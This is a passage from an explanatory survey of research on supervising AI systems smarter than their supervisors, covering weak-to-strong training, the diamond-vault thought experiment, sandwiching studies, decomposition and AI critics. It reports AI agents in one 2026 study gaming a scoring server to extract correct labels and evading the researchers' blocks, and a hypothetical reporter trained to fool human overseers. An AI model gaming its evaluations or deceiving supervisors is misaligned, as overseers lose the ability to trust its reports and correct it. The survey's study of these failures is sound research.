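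The confidence loss worked well on most language tasks when the student was far larger than the supervisor, though it did slightly worse than plain training for small students. It helped mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also measured how much a student would gain from stopping training at the best possible moment, which requires knowing the correct answers. When the gap in size between student and supervisor was large, stopping then added 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the loss had already prevented much of the copying that happens late in training.

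The loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, which helps if they are more accurate than the labels. But if the student, like the supervisor, rates a polished wrong answer as correct, the loss will make it more confident in that mistake. The method also relied on knowing that half the answers in each dataset were yes, because the rounding cutoff was set to produce that share.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the supervisor

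The supervisor's mistakes are much more dangerous if they follow a pattern, because the student can learn it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan with the best-looking footage. Some plans leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the cameras. The footage from these plans looks fine, but the AI must somehow have represented the tampering to predict it correctly.

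People would therefore like to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can only provide reliable labels for plans they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels:

- The **direct translator** converts what the AI has represented about the vault into an answer in human terms.
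- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers on simple plans, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. When a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. Training a system to satisfy the simulator would reward plans that fool people.

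This is a problem even with perfect labels, and plausible mistakes make it worse. If convincing footage fooled the labeller in 50 of 10,000 cases, the simulator can still match every label, while the translator's correct answers in those 50 cases are marked wrong. Training then favors the simulator. Accidental slips, such as pressing the wrong button, don't have this effect because neither reporter can predict them.

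Christiano and colleagues estimate how rare such errors would have to be. If training an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. If it takes a billion, the labels may need to be almost entirely free of error. They still consider this problem more tractable than the one that remains with perfect labels, and they suggest several remedies. One is to penalize only answers that people are confident are wrong. This would not help with polished wrong answers unless something first made people doubt their verdict, because they are confident about those too. Another suggestion, training an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, is meant to create that doubt.

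Another option is to add a training penalty that directly favors the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that the AI's internal state contains more detail than the footage. The counterexample is a simulator that uses this internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person watching the footage would consider.

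All of this is worst-case reasoning. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, however rare. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks tend to learn the supervisor's errors.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues ran several such experiments, in which they kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and varied the kind of mistake it made. The cleanest used science questions and very simple models that could only take a weighted sum of features from a larger network. In one version, the supervisor used some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes perfectly, and the student hardly improved on it. In another, the team flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first supervisor's, and the student did far better than its labels. When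 they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could reproduce, the student filtered out the flips but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, and ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor.

They then tried artificial errors on the language tasks. One set of labels was wrong on the longest questions, another on the shortest, and another on the questions a strong model was least sure about. Results varied widely, although every set was equally accurate. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the student learned them much faster than it learned the mistakes of a real small model. Length is also one of the features that lead people to approve flawed answers, but the experiment didn't simulate a judge who likes long answers, since it reversed the labels of long questions in both directions.

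In the most extreme test, the team made imitation trivial by adding to every question a sentence in which the speaker gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. Plain training recovered 0.2% of the gap, down from about 20% on the original tasks. Training with the confidence loss recovered 4.6%, with a wide margin of error, down from about 80%. So a method that looks excellent when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict can fail almost completely when they are easy to predict.

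Real small models fall somewhere in between, and the results with them were more encouraging. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. One pretrained network's errors seem hard for another to fit from limited data.

Burns and colleagues doubt that this will carry over to human supervisors. Their student models had not been trained to predict the outputs of small language models, but a model pretrained on human writing has had extensive training in predicting what people will think and say. A rater's weakness for confident prose could therefore be much easier for it to learn than a tiny model's quirks were for GPT-4. They call this difference "imitation saliency", and it suggests that their main results are too optimistic about the kind of error that matters most for convincing answers.

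They concede another difference, which they call pretraining leakage. GPT-4 had probably read internet text, written by people who knew the answers, that contained many of the facts it needed for the language tasks. Nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for a future model to read, so that knowledge may be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this, because the student had learned from pictures without labels and still recovered 41.5% of the gap.

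A supervisor could label only the easy cases and trust the student to handle the rest. This avoids the supervisor's mistakes, but the student must then generalize from easy cases to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse.

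Another result suggests that training on flawed labels need not erase what the student knows. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe of the network's internal activity, trained on correct labels, answered 72% of questions correctly. After the network had trained on weak labels, a probe trained the same way reached 78%, which was better than the network's own answers. The correct answers had become easier to extract from the network's internal activity, even though its outputs still contained the supervisor's errors. But training the probe required correct labels, which a supervisor lacks on the questions that matter.

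### What the theory guarantees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student must improve on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. For predictions that are numbers, measure the error between two sets of predictions by their average squared difference. Then

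error(student, truth) ≤ error(supervisor, truth) − error(student, supervisor)

They call the last term the misfit. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The student finds the function that best fits the supervisor's labels, out of all those it is able to learn.
- The set of learnable functions is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network.
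- The truth is in that set.

The theorem holds whatever function the supervisor's labels follow. The proof is geometric, treating the learnable functions as a convex region and the supervisor's labels as a point outside it. The student ends up at the point in the region nearest the supervisor. Since the truth also lies in the region and the region is convex, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which rearranges into the inequality above.

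To see what this implies for convincing answers, suppose a rater's score for an answer is

score = quality + 0.4 × polish + 0.3 × quirk

where the quirk is some habit of the rater that the student cannot represent. Let the three quantities be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The rater's error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. A student that can learn any weighted sum of quality and polish fits the scores best with quality + 0.4 × polish. Its misfit is 0.3² = 0.09, and its own error is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. It has improved on the rater, as the theorem guarantees, but all of the rater's preference for polish is still there.

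Errors that favor convincing answers are therefore consistent with the theorem's assumptions, but they make its guarantee very weak. A student that can learn what convinces the rater will fit the labels closely, and the theorem guarantees only a small improvement when the misfit is small. In the example, a student that couldn't detect polish would have learned the true quality exactly, so a better grasp of what people find convincing makes the student worse.

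The other assumptions hold only loosely for language models. Training usually changes the whole network, so the learnable functions need not form a convex set, and most of Burns and colleagues' tasks had yes-or-no answers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and partly relaxes the need for convexity. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, molecular properties and student essay scores, the improvement was usually close to the misfit.

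This would be very useful if it held in general, since a developer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers. But it depends on the student being able to learn the truth. When Charikar and colleagues instead had a worse model learn from a better one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had *lost*.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that without this assumption, no amount of unlabelled data can establish whether training on a supervisor's labels will reduce the student's error. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which the supervisors give the same labels and the students learn the same functions, but the truth differs. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Telling the two worlds apart requires some correct answers. The analysis covers only students that respond linearly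 to their labels. For these students, the number of correct answers needed doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation, so a modest set of expert-checked answers might help a lot.

Li and Cai also generalize the point about polish. A student reproduces the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, so a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the student will learn. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. A careless rater whose mistakes look random to the student could therefore be a better teacher than a careful one who consistently favors confident prose.

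*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly attributes weak-to-strong gains to differences between what the two models know. For example, a 60% accurate student could reach 75% after learning from a 70% accurate supervisor, because each may be right where the other is wrong. This explanation gives little reason to expect such gains when the student and the supervisor find the same wrong answers convincing.

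### Biased labels and better labels

Much of the later research assumes cleaner conditions than a developer would face. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that both the supervisor and the data it labels often carry systematic biases, such as medical labels skewed toward certain groups of patients. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes a setting in which the weak labels are biased in this way, and finds that a student trained on them would not converge on the truth even with unlimited data. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical to implement.

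Another approach is to identify which labels to trust. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels their supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer did at 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on learning when a weak teacher is reliable, cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can cause a student to fail altogether when the test data differ from the training data. Plausible wrong answers produce confidently wrong labels, so filtering by the supervisor's confidence is a poor way to remove them.

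A developer could also try to improve the labels before the strong model learns from them. For example, copies of the strong model could debate each question, and the weak model could read their arguments before labeling it. But the weak model might first need practice judging such arguments on questions with known answers. A human judging a hard question may never have had that practice, and may believe the more persuasive debater.

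AI agents have achieved the highest score so far. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

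One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, deals with patterned errors directly. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction matches the label. It then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the label with that prediction. The strong model's prediction outweighs the label where the supervisor seems unreliable, so the method, like the confidence loss, needs a strong model whose predictions are already fairly good before training. When the researchers tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise, because the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers also tried two ideas on other tasks. The best-performing one worked for both mathematics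 and coding, and the other worked only for mathematics.

The agents could also do something that the supervisor of a superhuman model could not: submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. They exploited this in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. For example, they changed a single prediction to see whether the score went up, which revealed the right answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to block such tricks, but the agents found new ones. Even without cheating, the correct labels determined which methods were kept. The 97% therefore shows how well a student can learn from weak labels when someone with the answers chooses the training method. A developer whose only judge is the supervisor being fooled would have to choose the method some other way.

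## Can non-experts with an AI assistant match experts?

A supervisor who can't judge an answer alone might be able to with help, and the most knowledgeable helper available is often the AI itself. The supervisor could ask it for facts, cross-examine it and check parts of its answer. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed sandwiching, a way for researchers to test whether this works, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021).

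### A model between two groups of people

Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3. The model had been trained on so much text about illnesses and remedies that it could plausibly give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but when people asked, it tended to write like a random internet user. People with less medical knowledge than the model contained would have to get its best advice out of it and find a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

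Cotra suggested choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Researchers would then look for a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. For example, people who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. In the discussion under the post, she agreed with a reader that the experts should only mark the result and take no part in the training, because no experts will be available to help once a model surpasses everyone.

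The same reader doubted that this would be easy and compared it to drawing up a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also a lawyer usually gets a much better contract. The reader also warned that a model trained this way might produce work that only looked good to its supervisors. Someone else pointed out that experimenters can turn capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time or hiding relevant facts, as many later experiments have done.

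Sandwiching also assumes that a technique that works while experts can check it has a good chance of working once they can't. Cotra expected this to hold, but no sandwiching experiment can test it directly. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why the technique worked.

### People with a chatbot did better than either alone

At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test of the idea, which they described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They simplified the idea by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts.

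Five people answered questions from MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions ranging from high school to professional level. Another five answered QuALITY questions about stories, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
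|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both MMLU and QuALITY, but they didn't match the experts. Individually, they closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY.

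Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they hardly counted as non-experts. Removing them made it harder to see cases where the model didn't help. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. A real supervisor gets no such feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much here, though, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

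Participants also became overconfident. On MMLU, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong. These made up about 16 of the group's 22 errors. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, and concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

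### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Participants credited their success to careful questioning. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, or put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question and looked for inconsistencies. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, analysed the transcripts and found that longer questioning was associated with worse results. Participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages on MMLU questions they answered correctly and 5.60 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the gap was wider, at 3.61 messages against 5.80 (extended version of the paper, 2025).

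Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simple rule of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 right by luck, for a score of 55. A model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers those 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the model supplies 39 more correct answers, for a total of 79. That is well above what either scores alone, but the person has also accepted all 21 of the model's errors on those 60 questions.

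The figures from the original experiment fit this rule well. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-choice questions could know 42.9% of the answers and guess the rest. Copying a model with an accuracy of 57.2% on everything else would give

42.9 + 0.571 × 57.2 ≈ 75.6%

The assisted participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard, and the participants' questioning probably got better answers from it than asking directly did. Still, the participants could have made the whole gain without catching any error they didn't already know was wrong.

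The rule also stops helping as models improve. Suppose a newer model correctly answers all 40 questions the person can judge and 54 of the other 60. The pair scores 94, the same as the model alone, and all six errors are on questions the person can't judge. Cotra's assumption would fail here, because the technique worked only while the person could answer questions that the model got wrong.

The message counts alone can't prove that participants followed this rule, since people may ask more about harder questions. QuALITY also showed no such pattern, with 4.53 messages before correct answers and 4.54 before wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues think the rule didn't help much there because nobody knew the stories in advance. But QuALITY participants could ask the model for a quotation supporting its answer and look for it in the story. Their 28-point gain is therefore better evidence of real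 checking, although it depended on having a reliable text to search.

### Two tests on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments in which prior knowledge would help very little. Their two-option questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an artificial language that hardly anyone speaks. They picked the questions so that the model would get exactly 75% right.

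In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had got right when the researchers asked it directly. The participants scored 55% before talking to the model. They then questioned it for as long as they liked, with tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants, but couldn't search the web. Half first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option, in effect a single-turn debate.

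People who only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its original answers. Those who also read the two arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong, in line with what Si and colleagues found for explanations on both sides.

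Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 correctly. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, the participant had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, put together useful information from them, or both. So questioning exposed some errors, but participants also rejected many correct answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they corrected the model's answer on about 9% of all questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on about 13%. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceived people competently, or one whose false beliefs were consistent.

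The main experiment gave people much more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 per question. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

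The guided group scored 73% and the other group 74%, so neither did better than GPT-4, which scored 75%. In the first wave, guided participants were slightly less accurate (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, whose participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Experts reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

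A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to compare averages precisely. But scores in the main groups clustered closely around what anyone could get by always agreeing with GPT-4, which suggests that many participants mostly deferred to it.

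### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. Participants had reason to believe that the AI was probably right, and many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as further support. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

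Even an unbiased person could reasonably become somewhat more confident after a search that finds no contradiction. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through misunderstandings, for 5% of right ones. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which raises a 75% chance to about 80%. Confidence rises by the same amount when the search fails to contradict a wrong answer. The experiment can't show how much of the rise was bias and how much was a sensible response to a weak search. Participants moved toward the AI's answer less when it was wrong, so their research had some value.

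When a supervisor researches a wrong answer and can't find the flaw, the answer looks better supported. If the supervisor's confidence is used to reward the AI, the extra research can increase the reward for wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods on two-choice questions, used lay people rather than experts as judges, and did not test debates with several turns. They expect confirmation bias may be weaker with better methods or easier questions, and say their null results are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The models they used were also far weaker than those of 2026.

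### Comparing a method with simply trusting the model

A judge who always believed a consultant that was wrong half the time would score only 50%, so a method can beat consultancy by a wide margin and still do worse than deferring to the model's own answers. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing methods with both deference and open consultancy. Beating deference shows that the judge contributes something, and beating open consultancy shows that the method helps the judge more than the model's own explanation does. In 2026, they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten open consultancy.

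Roger (2024) introduced the term "open consultancy" for an AI that chooses its side and has also been trained to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. GPT-4 had no such training for the experiment, so the version of open consultancy tested there was easier to beat.

Deference becomes harder to beat as models improve. Let p be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that a judge corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the judge wrongly overrules. On two-choice questions, the judge beats deference only if

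(1 − p) × c > p × w

In the preliminary experiment, c was 37.5% and w was about 18%. At that value of c, a judge improves on the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time only if w is below 12.5%. If the model is right 95% of the time, w has to be below 2%. This may help explain the results of 106 experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues, whom Recchia and colleagues cite. When an AI outperformed people, teams of people and AI usually did worse than the AI alone.

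But training depends on more than the judge's overall accuracy. A judge who always defers approves every answer, and training on those approvals teaches the model nothing. The participants in the preliminary experiment agreed with about 82% of the model's correct answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. In the simple model of training from the first table, one round with those approval rates would raise the share of correct answers from 75% to about 80%. So a judge who is less accurate than the model can still improve it for a while, though the remaining errors will increasingly be ones the judge can't catch. It would help if studies always reported c and w separately, not just overall accuracy.

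Even a good method might fail if its users already know the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues call this the implicit consultancy effect. Someone asked to judge whether a powerful model is safe may expect it to be, because it has been right about so much else, and may interpret all later evidence based on that expectation. They suggest testing for this effect by showing judges the model's default answer before applying the method.

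### Results with newer models

By 2026, non-experts with AI help had outperformed experts on some tests, but they could have done so without successfully overseeing the AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared AI-assisted novices with experts and with AI models alone. The assisted novices beat the experts on a virology test (28% against 22%) and a human pathogens test (41% against 31%). On a molecular biology test, the assisted novices scored 25%, the experts 33%, and AI alone 49%. A novice who copied the AI's answers on that test would have scored almost twice as high as the average assisted novice, and well above the experts. The novices did add something on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many fields, where they scored 28% against 21% for the best model alone.

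In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used sandwiching to study a different difficulty, telling a model what one wants. A user asks for a website in one sentence, and an AI has to write a detailed specification that matches the user's wishes. Their system breaks the task into a tree of small decisions and, for each one, asks the user to choose between or rank a few options. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care.

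With Gemini 2.5 Pro, specifications met 55% of the user's requirements under this method and 36% after free conversation, a relative improvement of 54%, which is the paper's headline figure. A tool that asked the user nothing reached 46%, so the method's relative gain over no conversation was about 19%. Free conversation did worse than no conversation with Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but slightly better with GPT-5. The main results come from simulated users and an AI judge. The users also knew what they wanted, so the study doesn't show whether people could reject a convincing falsehood.

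The clearest positive result with real people comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which asked online workers to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual workers were right about 75.1%. Adding people to a more accurate AI usually lowers its accuracy, so that was the expected result here.

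Jain and colleagues avoided this by using people only where the AI was unsure. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the majority verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of workers was right 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

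The researchers then tried nine ways of helping workers with the difficult sentences. The only one that significantly improved accuracy was showing workers the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided that harm but didn't improve accuracy. When several workers voted using the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

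This result is better than deferring to the AI, and it suggests that an assistant should give people something they can check without telling them what to conclude. That fits the QuALITY participants' success with quotations. But after more practice, workers were considerably more accurate on their own, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning now lowered their accuracy. Dividing the work according to the AI's confidence still helped.

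The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. Going by the published figures, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence exceeded the cutoff. The system accepted those verdicts without human review, and they account for roughly three-quarters of the errors in the final result. Choosing the cutoff also required correct labels, which Jain and colleagues got from careful human raters. On questions that no person can answer reliably, a supervisor would have to find confident errors some other way.

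## Do critiques and smaller subtasks help a supervisor find hidden errors?

People who can't tell whether a long answer is right can often tell whether a quotation supports a sentence or a column of figures adds up. Two kinds of methods try to use this ability. Decomposition splits an evaluation into parts small enough for a person to judge, and critiques point the person to specific flaws. Both rely on AI assistants, so the supervisor also has to decide when to believe them.

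### Recursive reward modelling on a long report

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants trained on easier tasks help people judge a harder one. Suppose a city wants an AI to write a long report on flood defences, but no official has the time or expertise to check it.

1. Officials train assistant A to find the passage in a source that bears on a given sentence, and to redo calculations. They can judge this work unaided, by reading the passage next to the sentence or repeating a sum.
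2. They train assistant B to review a chapter. B might object that a cost estimate leaves out maintenance. The officials use A to look up B's sources and redo its arithmetic, and they reward B for reviews that hold up.
3. They train system C to write the whole report. B reviews each chapter, the officials rate the report with the help of these reviews, and C learns from the ratings.

Critiques and smaller subtasks help only if evaluating something is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which can be very hard, although anyone can check a proposed trip. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer takes as much knowledge as giving it. Leike and colleagues expect it to hold again if the AI must also explain its answer, but readers in Si and colleagues' experiment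 did worse than chance when the explanation was wrong.

The round trip also shows a limit of checking. When a network has no such trip, no known method can always prove that quickly. Similarly, one false citation can discredit a report, but a review that finds no errors may have missed some.

The checks must also cover everything that matters. If no assistant looks for cheaper options that the report omits, training does not reward C for including them. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of checks and another point out what the list omits.

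The last requirement is that errors do not grow from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether this can be achieved. Suppose the officials reward A for passages that only seem to support a sentence. They might, for example, accept a source that gives a similar figure for the right river but a different decade. A then learns to offer such passages, B's reviews let the false claims through, and C learns to write more of them. The officials have again mistaken a plausible answer for a correct one, this time when judging A, and two assistants now appear to confirm C's false claims.

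Running A's checks several times won't fix this if every run misses the same kind of false citation.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a closely related method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to imitate the combined answer without splitting the question, and the improved copies help with harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, by contrast, the model learns from ratings that people give with help from assistants.

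Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the questions, so the experiment didn't test whether people can divide real questions into useful parts.

### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on a real task using OpenAI's GPT-3. The training books were mostly novels and averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into short sections, and the model summarized the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. Labelers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, looking only at the text the model had received at that step. Without decomposition,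 each training example would have cost over 50 times as much, because labelers would have had to read the whole book.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

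Summaries of whole books also scored well below summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. For example, if each of four rounds of summarizing keeps 90% of the important points, only about 66% (0.9⁴) remain. Training on the upper levels didn't fix this; a model trained on only the first branch of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

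Some errors would be hard for anyone in the process to catch. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know this and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next level would see only that summary, so a chapter summary that repeated the mistake would look accurate. Decomposition can also lose a theme that builds through many details, if each is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

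These models are long out of date, but newer systems face the same difficulty. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of AI agents for mathematical research, checks the assembled proof as well as its sections, because sections that each look right may rest on different assumptions or leave out a case. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim helped when each part had its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. Otherwise, splitting could make no difference or do harm.

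People can still trust an assistant too much when its answer is split into claims. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the assistant explained its reasoning and gave a verdict for each claim in a sentence. When the assistant was wrong, its reasoning and verdicts still misled workers.

### Critiques of summaries

An assistant can also read a whole answer and point out what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using short summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Labelers listed every flaw they could find. Some also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

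With critiques, labelers listed about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose. Labelers found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without help. They may have just believed whatever the critic wrote, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without.

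This is good evidence that critiques can help people reject text that someone wrote to fool them, although labelers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. It was also an easy case, because labelers could check the critiques themselves. They had the passage in front of them and needed at most about ten minutes for the task.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain all the flaws it recognizes. They compared three quantities:

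- **Production:** the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Recognition:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model picks the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Explanation:** the quality of the better of two answers, when a person picks the one for which the model's critique identifies the less serious flaw.

Models were better at recognizing flawed summaries than at explaining the flaws, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, they did better at explaining. The summary result suggests that a model may detect that an answer is bad without telling the supervisor why. Or it may recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries tend to have flaws. Either way, the supervisor gets the model's judgment without a reason they can check.

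### A critic for code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programs that ChatGPT had written for users. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs, describe each one as if they had found it in a review, and check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries. The programmers then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, through RLHF. Because the programmers knew about the bug, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

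CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did.

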